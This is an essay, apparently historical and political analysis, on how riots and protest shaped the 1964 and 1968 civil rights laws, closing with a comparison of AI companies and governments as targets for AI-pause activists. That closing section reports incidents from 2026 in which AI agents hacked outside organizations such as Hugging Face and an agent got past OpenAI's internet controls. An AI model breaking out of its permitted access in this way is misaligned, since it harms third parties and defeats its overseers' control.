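| 1 March | Cloture fails again, with Dirksen now in favour; the Kerner Commission reports |
| 4 March | Cloture succeeds |
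| 11 March | Senate passes the bill, 71 to 20 |
| 28 March | House Rules Committee begins hearings |
| 4 April | James Earl Ray murders King in Memphis; riots follow across the country |
| 9 April | Rules Committee sends the bill to the House floor |
| 10 April | House accepts the Senate's text, 250 to 172 |
| 11 April | Johnson signs the Civil Rights Act of 1968 |

The Senate, where the 1966 bill had failed, passed the 1968 bill 24 days before King was murdered. Accounts that credit his death or the April riots for the Fair Housing Act, as the bill's housing section became known, leave out that vote. Even Joseph Califano, Johnson's chief domestic aide, was unsure of the order in a 1987 interview. He remembered the bill as out of committee and "maybe even out of the Senate" when King died.

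The Kerner Commission did not start the Senate's change of course either, because Dirksen had already introduced his compromise when the commission reported. Johnson had appointed the commission, led by Governor Otto Kerner of Illinois, to study the riots. It warned that the country was moving toward two separate and unequal societies and recommended a housing law covering all homes, which went further than Dirksen's compromise.

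### Why Dirksen changed sides

According to Mathias and Morris, Dirksen gave three reasons on the Senate floor: unrest in the cities, the discrimination Black soldiers would face on returning from Vietnam, and the slowness of the states. The first reason would support a flank effect, or at least an effect of riots. But he was explaining a complete reversal, and his most recent biographer, Byron Hulsey, calls the claim about unrest a "sham". Earlier biographers thought he feared that voters would blame Republicans for any further riots, although Zasloff notes that they offer no evidence.

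Dirksen was also losing control of his party in the Senate. In 1966 most Republican senators had voted against cloture. On 20 February 1968 they split 18 to 18, and when one more conservative changed his mind, Dirksen was in the minority of his own party. The 1966 elections had produced a backlash and gone badly for House Democrats, but they had also improved the chances of fair housing by bringing several Republicans who supported civil rights into the Senate, including Brooke.

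Zasloff suspects a deal as well. Dirksen was ill, supported an unpopular war and faced re-election that autumn. On 27 February, the day after Dirksen said he was open to a compromise, Mayor Richard Daley of Chicago passed over three well-known Democrats and chose the obscure William Clark to run against him. Johnson had told his aides that Dirksen would support the bill, adding "don't ask me what I had to give him." Zasloff admits he has no direct witness, and that Daley also picked weak candidates in years when no civil rights bill was at stake. He claims only a "reasonable probability", which his footnote says could be as low as five percent. The division among Republicans is better documented and may be enough by itself to explain Dirksen's shift.

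Johnson's reasons for seeking a housing law in February 1968 had little to do with Black Power. The Tet Offensive had discredited his optimism about Vietnam, Senator Eugene McCarthy was challenging him for the Democratic nomination, and Senator Robert Kennedy might do the same. Conservatives in Congress were resisting new spending. In Zasloff's account, Johnson needed to win back liberals without spending money or retreating from the war, and a housing law would do that.

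Dirksen's switch was not enough, but six more Republicans and a Democrat, Howard Cannon of Nevada, had joined him by 4 March. Cannon owed his seat to Black voters in Las Vegas, who had backed him by 3,583 votes to 183 in an election he won by 48. Others wanted the Senate to move on to other business after eight weeks. None of these motives depended on fear of militants, though the riots of 1967 had put pressure on Congress to act and probably made it harder to drop the subject.

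### The House after King's death

The Rules Committee, which decides when and how the House debates a bill, had planned to do nothing until 9 April, but under pressure it brought its hearings forward. On 28 March Emanuel Celler, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, asked it to let the House accept the Senate's text, according to the published hearings, *Providing for Agreeing to the Senate Amendment to the Bill (H.R. 2516)* (House Committee on Rules, 1968). The hearings continued on 4, 5, 8 and 9 April, so the committee was working on the bill on the day Martin Luther King was murdered.

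Rioters came close enough to the Capitol that Johnson called out the National Guard in Washington. He also wanted advisers around him, and Califano recalled bringing in Leon Higginbotham, a Black judge from Philadelphia, and getting Louis Martin, a Black adviser to the Democratic Party, off a golf course. On 9 April the Rules Committee voted 8 to 7 against allowing a motion to send the bill to a conference with the Senate, which could have delayed or weakened it.

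William Colmer of Mississippi, the committee's chairman, complained of "legislating under the gun". In a newspaper report held by the Bentley Historical Library, he said he was confident that the administration had lacked the votes before King died. His claim is weak evidence because he opposed the bill and wanted people to see it as the product of panic. According to a letter from Republican supporters in the Dole Archives, about 200 members were ready to vote for the Senate's text. The measure got 250 votes on 10 April, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 90th Congress > House > Vote 295*. If the letter was written before the assassination, that was a striking gain, but the letter has no firm date and could equally describe the position a few days later.

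The House had passed its own housing bill in 1966 with 259 votes, but the Democrats had since lost 47 seats, so a new majority needed more Republicans. The murder and the riots probably sped up the vote and may have supplied some of the margin. They did not create the bill, and whether it would have passed without them depends on how much one trusts Colmer.

The roll call also doesn't show which members voted yes out of respect for King and which did so to calm Washington. The House acted six days after King's murder, while cities were still recovering from riots. Twenty-three members addressed both the murder and the riots in a statement in the Congressional Record (1968). They mourned King as the hope of equality without violence, called the riots a reaction to "the oppression of a race", and urged the House to pass the bill.

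### What the Act gave and what it punished

Time's *Opening the Doors* (1968) estimated that the Act covered about 80 percent of the country's housing. Its exemptions resembled those Mathias had devised for Mrs. Murphy. Dirksen had removed the housing department's power to issue orders, so the department could only try to persuade people who discriminated to stop. Many historians have concluded that Congress designed the law to fail. Zasloff disagrees and blames the officials who made little use of it. He argues that the attorney general could sue over any pattern of discrimination, and that courts read this power broadly. Mathias, who voted for the Act, later said it "lacked teeth" in practice and worked for years to strengthen it.

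The same Act made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot. If Mathias's account of the procedure is correct, this anti-riot section must already have been in the bill when King died, because the House accepted the Senate's text and barred amendments. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, dates the addition to the week after King's death, but his own counts of speeches in Congress fit the earlier date. They show a burst of talk about riots in the week of 3 March, when there was no large riot but Congress was considering anti-riot legislation.

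Congress had therefore paired open housing with punishment for riot leaders in the Civil Rights Act of 1968 before the worst riots of that year. Some members could accept open housing more easily because they could tell voters about the anti-riot section. According to EBSCO, that section at first calmed many people's fears of more riots. The Act is evidence both for and against the claim that riots "worked".

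### Riots, protest and money

Many scholars have asked whether unrest brought money to poor Black neighbourhoods. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1971 that officials make concessions to buy off mass unrest. Wasow (2020) reviews the studies that followed in *Agenda Seeding*. Richard Fording found that under certain conditions political violence by Black Americans led to higher spending on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor mothers. John Skrentny found that the sense of crisis after the riots helped persuade white business and political leaders to support affirmative action. Other researchers found no effect, or found serious faults in the methods of studies that reported one.

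Disorder also led to more spending on the police. Wasow lists several studies that found this, including James Button's 1978 book and a later article by Fording. Fording's article is therefore evidence for both the welfare and the policing response, which are compatible because a frightened government can spend on both in the same year.

None of this is quite a flank effect, because the welfare payments went to poor families rather than to the Urban League or the NAACP.

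The study of War on Poverty money in Jacobin compares counties by civil rights activity, not by riots. It found that counties with such activity received almost 50 percent more money, and that the extra money rose with the level of activity. Officials may have feared protest. But the programme was also supposed to give poor residents a part in running it, and a county with an active movement already had people who could form a committee and apply. Such counties could therefore have received more money even if officials did not feel threatened.

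Richard Boone, who worked on the task force that designed the programme, said that its rule on participation "could not have been written before the flowering of the Civil Rights Movement". The rule was part of a 1964 law, drafted before the Watts riot and mostly before the Harlem riot. Jacobin traces the law to fears of both urban delinquency and political agitation, but Boone credited the movement without saying that anyone feared it.

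Local politicians could also keep the money away from militants. Daley controlled Chicago's anti-poverty programme so tightly that "the slightest hint of militancy" disqualified a group, according to the columnist Mike Royko, whom Zasloff quotes. If other mayors did the same, anti-poverty grants would have favoured non-militant organizations, as Haines predicts. But the mayors would have been doing it to protect their political machines, and Daley treated King's nonviolent campaign as a threat to his machine too.

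### Riots and votes

Wasow's article is the fullest attempt to measure the electoral damage from the riots. It extends the 2015 study that Chenoweth and Schock cited against Haines. Wasow used counts of Black-led protests and county results from the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He treated a county as exposed if a protest of some size took place within 100 miles, roughly the area local news might cover, during the two years before an election. He focused on counties that were at least 90 percent white, so that the results would mostly reflect white voters.

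His main method compares each county with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between places such as rural Iowa and suburban Newark. It does not control for other changes that coincided with a riot, so he added a second method, based on rainfall, for the riots after King's murder.

People are less likely to gather in the street when it rains. If rain in early April 1968 made riots less likely but had no other connection with the November vote, it divided counties almost at random into those more and less likely to be near a riot. Wasow used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's murder to predict which counties would be near a riot, then tested whether this predicted exposure, rather than the actual riots, was related to the fall in the Democratic vote.

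| Comparison, in counties at least 90 percent white | Change in Democratic share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Near nonviolent protest, 1964–72 | About +1.6 |
| Near violent protest, 1964–72 | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Near the riots of April 1968, rainfall method | −5.6 to −7.9 |

Simpler comparisons for April 1968 that did not use rainfall gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. As a check, Wasow repeated the rainfall test for the days before the murder and for 11 to 30 April, when few riots took place, and found no detectable relation between rain and the vote. If wet counties had been turning against the Democrats more slowly for some other reason, the same pattern might well have appeared on those days.

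The checks are reassuring but not conclusive. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties may provide only a few independent observations, and the regions that were wet that week could have differed politically by chance. The rainfall estimates are also three to five times as large as the simpler ones. Perhaps they describe only the places where the weather determined whether people rioted, or perhaps the method overstates the effect. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

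Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times as if King had lived and the 137 riots that followed his death had not happened. In each county exposed to the riots, he shifted about two points of the vote from the Republican, Richard Nixon, to the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey. Humphrey won about 75 percent of the simulated elections. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio and won with 275 electoral votes.

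The two-point shift is close to Wasow's smaller estimates, so the simulation is more cautious than it could have been. But the simulation assumes that every voter Humphrey lost went to Nixon, although some surely chose George Wallace, who was also running. It also removes King's murder along with the riots. Had King lived, he would have led the Poor People's Campaign to Washington that spring, and nobody knows how white voters would have reacted. The simulation shows that a shift of this size could have decided a close election, but it does not establish that the riots elected Nixon.

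To explain how distant protests could reach voters, Wasow compared almost 275,000 front-page headlines from seven newspapers with polls. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, around the time of Birmingham. Concern about crime and disorder was low until the mid-1960s and reached 41 percent in August 1967. Headlines about civil rights tended to follow nonviolent protest, and headlines about riots followed violence. Data on the amount of protest also improved predictions of later headlines and speeches in Congress, which is evidence that the protests came first but doesn't prove that they caused the headlines or speeches.

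In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ryan Enos, another political scientist, urged caution about applying these findings to the present. Racial tension in the 1960s was close to its peak for the century, he said, and the destruction was far greater than in recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues had found that a riot in Los Angeles moved some voters to the left on local education measures. So riots do not always reduce the left's vote, even if those of April 1968 did.

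### One riot in Los Angeles

The findings on money and votes conflict less than they seem to, because different people were responding at different times. A president or an agency can release money within weeks, and has strong reason to do so during a riot. White voters have to wait for an election. Those in the suburbs may get none of the money but see the riot on television every night. Decisions about police budgets and welfare rules come later still, and officials whom these voters have since elected may make them.

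Within weeks of the Watts riot, Los Angeles was promised the federal money that Yorty's disputes with Washington had been holding up. The following year Yorty ran against California's governor, Pat Brown, in the Democratic primary. King had praised Brown's response to the riot to Johnson as "marvelous". Brown won the primary, but Germany and colleagues write that Yorty then tacitly encouraged his supporters to vote for the Republican candidate, Ronald Reagan, who campaigned on "law and order" and won.

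## Why this government could concede

The Senate passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 but gave up on Johnson's housing bill in September 1966, when officials had more disorder to fear. Fear alone therefore does not explain when this government conceded. A government must also have the power to grant what a movement asks for, and its leaders must believe they can survive granting it. Kennedy and Johnson are usually thought to have had several advantages: Black voters and northern Democrats, federal authority, a reputation abroad to protect, and a demand they could meet.

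### Votes in the North and the South

Kennedy won the 1960 election by 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. Unlike many Black southerners, Black citizens in northern cities could vote freely, and some sociologists have concluded that presidents needed their votes. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone, 2003) quotes Jenkins's earlier claim that Black voters and the new middle class became "increasingly decisive" in close elections.

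But a margin this small makes almost any group look decisive. A group that cast 5 percent of the national vote could have wiped out Kennedy's popular-vote lead by moving one in fifty of its votes to Richard Nixon. This is only a rough guide, because presidents are elected state by state, but the same arithmetic applies to white southerners.

Kennedy was still trying to hold the Deep South when he proposed his bill. Segregationists in Louisiana wanted to replace the Democratic Party's electors on the 1964 ballot with independent ones, who could have refused to vote for him. On 3 June 1963, eight days before he announced the bill, Kennedy telephoned Governor Davis to ask for help stopping them. On 14 June he thanked Davis for defeating the plan, as Germany recounts.

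Kennedy had reason to worry about losing white southern voters. Kuziemko and Washington (2015), in *Why did the Democrats Lose the South*, find that from 1958 to 1961 southern whites with conservative racial views were especially likely to call themselves Democrats. That pattern disappeared after Kennedy introduced his civil rights bill. They attribute the party's entire relative decline among white southerners between 1958 and 1980 to the departure of these voters. Kennedy therefore risked losing votes in the South by seeking them in the North, so electoral incentives alone cannot explain why he favored the North.

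Avoiding civil rights legislation was also no longer protecting Kennedy's other reforms. HistoryNet explains that he had put off a major civil rights bill because he thought it would fail and doom his tax cut, school aid and medical insurance for the elderly. Southern legislators blocked his other reforms anyway. On 12 June, the day after his speech, a House leader told him that a bill to give more money to poor regions had failed. Both men blamed segregationists who disliked its desegregation rules and Republicans who had deserted it. A week later, southerners threatened to tie up his entire programme, according to Meisler's *Kennedy Proposes Civil Rights Reforms, Calls on Congress to End 'National Shame'*. That threat must have mattered less to Kennedy because his programme was already stuck.

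The statistical evidence is better for the importance of northern Democrats in Congress than for that of the close election, though it concerns protest, not concessions. Jenkins and colleagues counted nonviolent Black protests reported in the *New York Times* each year from 1948 to 1997. They compared the counts with northern Democrats' strength in Congress, which they set at zero under Republican presidents, who could veto those Democrats' bills. With other influences held constant, each additional point of strength was associated with about 3 percent more protest. The president's margin of victory had no detectable effect. They argue that allies in Washington made repression less likely and success more likely, so people protested more. This supports only part of the argument about concessions, because allies who make protest safer may still lack the votes to pass a bill.

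### What a president could do alone

In 1941 A. Philip Randolph planned a mass march on Washington against discrimination in the defence industries. Roosevelt headed it off by banning such discrimination by executive order, without asking Congress. The committee that enforced the ban had some success in the North but almost none in the South, according to research cited in Wright's *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2015).

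Kennedy had similar powers and faced similar limits. He could send troops, have the Justice Department sue school boards and registrars, and attach conditions to federal money. In July 1963 he discussed with his defence secretary how to desegregate facilities near southern military bases. Later that month a Louisiana senator complained to him that a rule against discrimination in highway contracts would turn contractors into "Sherlock Holmes", investigating their own companies. But his 1961 order requiring fair employment by government contractors had achieved little, and a Justice Department memorandum of March 1963 called the numerical gains "slight".

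None of these powers clearly reached a private restaurant that took no federal money. Federal courts had ruled against state laws that required segregation, and southern states had repealed most of them by the 1960s. But the Supreme Court had not settled whether an owner could turn Black customers away by his own choice. Kennedy needed a law to settle the question for the whole country, so he asked Congress to pass one under its power over interstate commerce.

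### Sixty Republicans and one Democrat

Authority in Washington was divided, and Kennedy could not pass the bill alone. He had to get it past southern committee chairmen and win about 60 Republican votes in the House to replace those of the segregationists in his own party. He sent Eugene Carson Blake, a Presbyterian leader, to ask former President Eisenhower for help winning those votes.

In October 1963 a stronger bill backed by House liberals nearly wrecked Kennedy's agreement with McCulloch. To defeat it, Kennedy wanted the vote of Roland Libonati, a Chicago congressman on the Judiciary Committee. On 28 October he called Mayor Daley, who could usually control the city's congressmen, and Daley assured him that Libonati would vote for "any goddamned thing you want". According to Germany, Libonati had other intentions. The compromise still got through the committee the next day, but Kennedy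 had needed the help of the House Republican leader, Charles Halleck, to defeat his own party's liberals. He telephoned Halleck to praise his part in it.

The bill was even harder to pass in the Senate, which voted 71 to 29 on 10 June 1964 to end the southern filibuster. All 100 senators voted, so the bill's supporters needed 67 votes, and the filibuster would have continued if five of the 71 had voted no. Johnson could persuade senators and trade with them, but he could not order them to vote yes.

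Authority was therefore divided until the law passed, and much less divided afterwards, because one rule now applied in every state. The committees and filibuster that had delayed the Act also protected it, since a repeal would have had to get past them too. Compliance still took work. Wright reports that civil rights groups began testing businesses within minutes of Johnson's signature, and that the Justice Department brought 93 cases in the first three years. Morrison's, the South's largest cafeteria chain, announced that it would serve Black customers "rather than buck the Federal Government".

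### Why a restaurant would not go first

Kennedy tried to persuade businesses to desegregate while he was still drafting the law. In a telegram of 29 May, Kennedy (1963) invited about 75 executives from theatres, hotels, variety stores and drugstores to a White House meeting on 4 June. It was one of eleven meetings in six weeks, with groups including governors, labour leaders, clergy and lawyers. Andrews and Gaby report that, by the end of the year, officials estimated that 1,558 civic leaders, 23 governors and 134 business executives had taken part.

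Officials asked these people to desegregate their own businesses, set up committees of Black and white residents and influence local news coverage. The president of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to all its members urging them to desegregate. Officials argued that voluntary action was still worthwhile because nobody could guarantee that a law would pass. They also wanted to reduce the immediate pressure, and they hoped that businesses that moved early would show the others that desegregation could work.

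Many business owners thought desegregating early would ruin them. In late 1959, two Nashville department store owners refused to serve Black customers because they expected to lose more business than they gained. The owner of a store in Greensboro, North Carolina, feared that desegregation would turn his part of downtown into "a kind of ghetto". Wright concludes that managers objected mainly for economic reasons, though their racial attitudes played some part.

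An example with invented numbers shows why they might all have refused even if they would all have gained by changing together. Suppose two similar restaurants, A and B, each have 100 white customers a day, and 20 Black residents would like to eat at either one. If only A serves them, it gains all 20 but loses 30 white customers to B. If both serve everyone, those 30 have no segregated restaurant to switch to. Each restaurant then loses five white customers, who stay home, and gains ten Black customers. Now suppose that protesters would drive away 15 customers from any restaurant that excludes Black people.

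| Restaurant A's choice | A's customers if B excludes | A's customers if B serves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude, with no protest | 100 | 130 |
| Exclude, with a protest outside | 85 | 115 |
| Serve everyone | 90 | 105 |

Without protests, businesses A and B each do better by excluding Black customers, whether or not the other does. Both therefore stay segregated and have 100 customers each, although each would have 105 if both integrated. A law that requires both to serve everyone brings each of them to 105.

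Protest alone gets only one of the two businesses to desegregate. With protesters outside and B still segregated, A prefers to serve everyone because it would then have 90 customers instead of 85. But when A desegregates, it loses customers to B, which keeps 115 customers by staying segregated and would have only 105 if it desegregated too.

Something like this happened in 1963. By the end of the year the Justice Department reported progress in 69 percent of southern cities and none in the rest. In a November memorandum, the department reported "virtually no breakthroughs" since mid-October. Another memorandum described a "curious patchwork pattern" in which theatres and most lunch counters had integrated but restaurants and drive-ins had not. Businesses that had changed felt unfairly treated, and some local agreements were in danger of collapsing.

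Atlanta was among the more successful cities at desegregating, but its mayor, Ivan Allen Jr., still wanted a federal law. Kennedy personally asked him to testify, according to the Atlanta History Center's *Ivan Allen Jr*. In *Statement by Ivan Allen, Jr., Mayor of Atlanta* (July 1963), Allen told senators that 18 hotels and motels had accepted Black convention delegates and that more than 30 leading restaurants had desegregated. One of the best restaurants had served 16 Black customers in its first week after desegregating. But he warned that these businesses might find it "convenient to go back to the old status" if Congress did nothing. He also asked that cities and businesses be given time to act before the federal government stepped in, so he was not simply repeating Kennedy's case.

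National drug and variety store chains reached the same conclusion. They told the administration privately that partial desegregation would prolong the uncertainty and could put the firms that complied at a disadvantage. Organized business offered almost no opposition when the House debated the ban. Wright told Stanford News that local operators were glad to have the decision taken out of local hands.

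The size of the loss these owners feared is harder to establish. By the summer of 1963, merchants in most large southern cities had found white customers' reactions much milder than they expected. If only 10 of the 100 white customers in the example had left A, it would have had 110 customers and gained by going first. In *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, Wright describes the paradox that profit-seeking businesses had to be forced to adopt a profitable policy. But Grabmeier (2022), in *How white consumers helped drive discrimination by businesses*, reports on a study that found white customers' preferences did encourage exclusion, and that suggests exclusion would not have ended without federal law. Both findings could be right if owners faced a real risk but exaggerated it, or if white customers objected less once protests had made change look inevitable.

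### America's reputation abroad

The historian Mary Dudziak argues that presidents had a reason to back civil rights because segregation hurt the United States in its Cold War competition with the Soviet Union for the support of newly independent countries. The law professor Derrick Bell had argued more broadly that Black Americans win legal gains when their interests converge with those of powerful whites. On this view, Kennedy could concede because white policymakers also stood to benefit.

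Politicians thought the foreign argument worth making. Allen ended his testimony by saying that abolishing segregation would make the nation again "the true champion of the free world". The US National Archives, in *President John F. Kennedy’s Message to Congress*, says the message of 19 June stressed the country's moral standing, and infers that Kennedy and his speechwriter had the Cold War in mind. But Kennedy (1963) opened *Special Message to the Congress on Civil Rights and Job Opportunities* with a danger at home, a "rising tide of discontent that threatens the public safety". Foreign governments were also paying attention. The British summary of August 1963 at The National Archives in London observed that white Americans were "readier to will the end than the means".

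Attempts to measure the effect of the Cold War have been less convincing. Jenkins and colleagues reasoned that a Republican president running for re-election between 1947 and 1964 would feel pressure to look good abroad, and that activists would see an opportunity. They found far more protest in such years. But their data contain only two, 1956 and 1960, and they included 1960 by counting Nixon, then vice president, as an incumbent. The Montgomery bus boycott was under way in 1956 and the student sit-ins began in 1960, so the result may reflect those campaigns more than Cold War pressure.

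Foreign opinion also does not explain the timing. The Cold War was already under way in February 1963, when Kennedy sent Congress a weak civil rights package, yet he did not propose a stronger bill until June. Pictures from Birmingham may have made American racism much more embarrassing abroad, in which case foreign pressure increased the effect of the protests.

Bell's argument is hard to test because after almost any concession, someone can find a white interest it served. The chain stores support it better than the Cold War does, since they told officials what they wanted before the law passed. But they wanted it only after years of sit-ins and boycotts had cost them money. If their interests converged with the movement's, the protesters had done much to bring that about.

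### A demand northern politicians could afford

The movement was asking for something officials could put into a statute. Kennedy sent a drafted bill with his message of 19 June, and its long title, printed in U.S. House of Representatives' *Civil Rights* (1963), lists its purposes, including court orders against discrimination in public accommodations. The appendix to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Civil Rights Public Accommodations* (1964) includes rival bills on the same subject by Senators Dodd and Cooper and Representative Lindsay. When Wilkins testified for the ban in July (*humiliation stalks them*, 1963), he could support a specific section of the bill. Enforcement was also fairly simple, since a Black customer could find out whether a restaurant obeyed by walking in.

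Northern politicians risked little by supporting the ban, because it would mainly change the law in the South. By 1964 nearly every state outside the South, including Illinois and New York, already had a law against discrimination in public accommodations, and no southern state was close to having one.

Congress protected the North even in the part of the Act that seemed most likely to affect it. Wright accepts Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast's argument that Dirksen changed the ban on job discrimination mainly to shield northern employers. The government had to show a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, which was easier in the South, where job ladders were openly segregated, than in places where bias was subtler. The rule sending complaints to state agencies first also shielded northern employers, because none of the 28 states with a fair employment commission was southern.

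Kennedy distinguished demands that were politically easy to meet from harder ones when he met Birmingham's white leaders in September 1963. In the Miller Center's *We've got to make progress in this area* (2024), he calls his proposal "a relatively mild bill" and says the hard part is secondary schools where 30 or 40 percent of the pupils would be Black. He says white families were "just running out of Washington" and that nobody wanted that. White families could leave a northern city's schools for the same reason, so his own supporters might face the problem he was describing.

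The ban was still a serious concession. Wright warns that it looks minor now only because it worked so quickly and completely. White southerners had fought it for years, and Black travellers had lived with the humiliation and hardship of being turned away.

### What had changed by 1966

Two of the proposed conditions can be compared across the four main bills of the decade, using the yearly figures in Jenkins and colleagues.

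| Year and bill | President's margin in the previous election, in points | Northern Democrats' strength in Congress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, Civil Rights Act | 0.2 | 34.9 | Passed |
| 1965, Voting Rights Act | 22.6 | 38.5 | Passed |
| 1966, housing bill | 22.6 | 38.5 | Died in the Senate |
| 1968, Civil Rights Act with fair housing | 22.6 | 34.5 | Passed |

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act after Johnson had won by a landslide, so a close presidential election was not necessary. Northern Democrats were probably necessary for all three laws, since southern Democrats would not have supplied the votes. But northern Democrats were as strong in 1966 as in 1965, and federal authority had not shrunk, so a decline in either cannot explain why the housing bill failed. Jenkins and colleagues think diplomatic pressure from the Cold War lasted until about 1968, when détente and the new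 civil rights laws had removed it. If they are right, the pressure was still present when the housing bill failed and had faded by the time a housing law passed.

Most of Dirksen's Republicans now refused to end debate, partly because the demand had moved from southern restaurants to housing in every state. A national housing law would have bound every seller and estate agent equally, as the Act of 1964 had bound every restaurant. But that reassured only people who expected to lose nothing once everyone obeyed. A white homeowner who thought Black neighbors would lower the value of his house expected to lose money even if every other seller followed the law.

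Some officials had expected this. In February 1964, before the Civil Rights Act passed, Oberdorfer wrote to Robert Kennedy that desegregating restaurants would "do a penniless Negro little good" and that job discrimination was not confined to the South, as Andrews and Gaby quote him. Johnson accepted the larger aim in his Howard speech, promising that the White House conference would help Black Americans "move from equality in law to equality in fact". Congress could ban segregated restaurants with a few paragraphs of law, but equality in fact would have required years of spending and a decision about who should pay. Johnson did not mention the conference in his autobiography, according to *1966 White House Conference on Civil Rights*.

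In 1968 Congress eventually passed a housing law that imposed burdens on northern whites, though only after it had weakened the law's enforcement and several more Republicans had come to support it. A demand therefore did not strictly have to fall mainly on the South to win a concession, but demands that did were far easier to win, and after 1965 the movement had fewer of them left.

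## How AI companies and governments compare as targets

Activists who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) can pressure the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or the governments that could regulate them. A company can stop work without a legislature's approval, but it cannot make its competitors stop. The United States government can impose rules on every company in the country, although in 2026 the president did not want to do so.

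### The protest groups

The best-known groups differ sharply in their methods, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of local groups, in 2023. It wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Training is the stage at which a company builds a model from large amounts of data. PauseAI holds small protests outside company offices and forbids its members to break the law.

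Stop AI began in 2024 because, according to PauseAI, PauseAI's leaders would not let the founders take illegal direct action. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group's supporters have also heckled speakers at AI safety meetings. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI company Conjecture, runs advertising campaigns and lobbies instead of holding demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

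In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats from a person linked to Stop AI. Stop AI alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's American branch said it had never worked with Stop AI and restated its commitment to nonviolence and the law. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the vast majority of AI activists condemn violence. If the allegation is true, the case resembles what Jerome Smith told Robert Kennedy about himself in 1963, because the danger came from a member of a nonviolent group.

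More moderate organizations have quickly distanced themselves from violent talk. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired a podcaster to direct its public work, then parted with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks. The NAACP treated its armed adviser in Florida much the same way.

The protests grew in 2026. Nearly 200 people marched past three AI companies in San Francisco in March, and about 400 marched on 11 July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Joe Wilkins' *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026) reports that on 10 August police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners for the national walkout on 20 October, including a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's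 March. The protesters wanted Congress to regulate AI and freeze its rapid development, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

None of these groups could accept terms on behalf of the others, whereas the heads of the NAACP and Urban League could at least claim to do so. The best evidence of a flank effect would be a company or official becoming more willing to deal with a group such as ControlAI and citing Stop AI as the reason.

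### Staff, customers and investors

AI companies have no voters, but their skilled staff can pressure them by resigning, signing letters and talking to reporters. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked outside companies, including the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow its most advanced work.

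Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in May, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Within a day, at least 22 elected leaders responded by calling for regulation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). By late November, according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

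Customers and investors are less likely to ask for a pause. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that a slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions. Investors, many of whom see data center construction as essential to the AI boom, were alarmed when voters restricted it in November. The four plaintiffs do not speak for all customers, but their suit shows that a company can face pressure against caution as well as for it.

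OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios's August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused again in late September after an agent got past its internet controls. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

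The incidents explain when the companies paused and what they paused. The marchers of 11 July had demanded commitments to stop before these pauses, so they could have influenced the companies, but Financial Express found no direct response to their demands. Townhall's account goes from the Hugging Face incident to the staff letter, then to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a White House agreement, and gives protesters no role. A message from an executive citing the protests as a reason to pause would change this assessment.

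A later delay is harder to attribute to a single incident. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei confirmed some of the reporting about worried employees and said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model for six weeks. Staff concern may have contributed. If so, the company was responding to people it depended on, and there would still be no evidence that a more radical outside group had made the employees more persuasive.

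### A pause that rivals would share

Stop the AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco marches, demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing the development of advanced models if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. This would deal with the problem southern restaurants faced in 1963, because no company would have to stop alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in January 2026 that he thought he would support a collective pause. But a conditional promise has no effect until someone can verify that the other laboratories have kept theirs.

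Amodei called for industry coordination on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks soon became evidence in the consumers' lawsuit.

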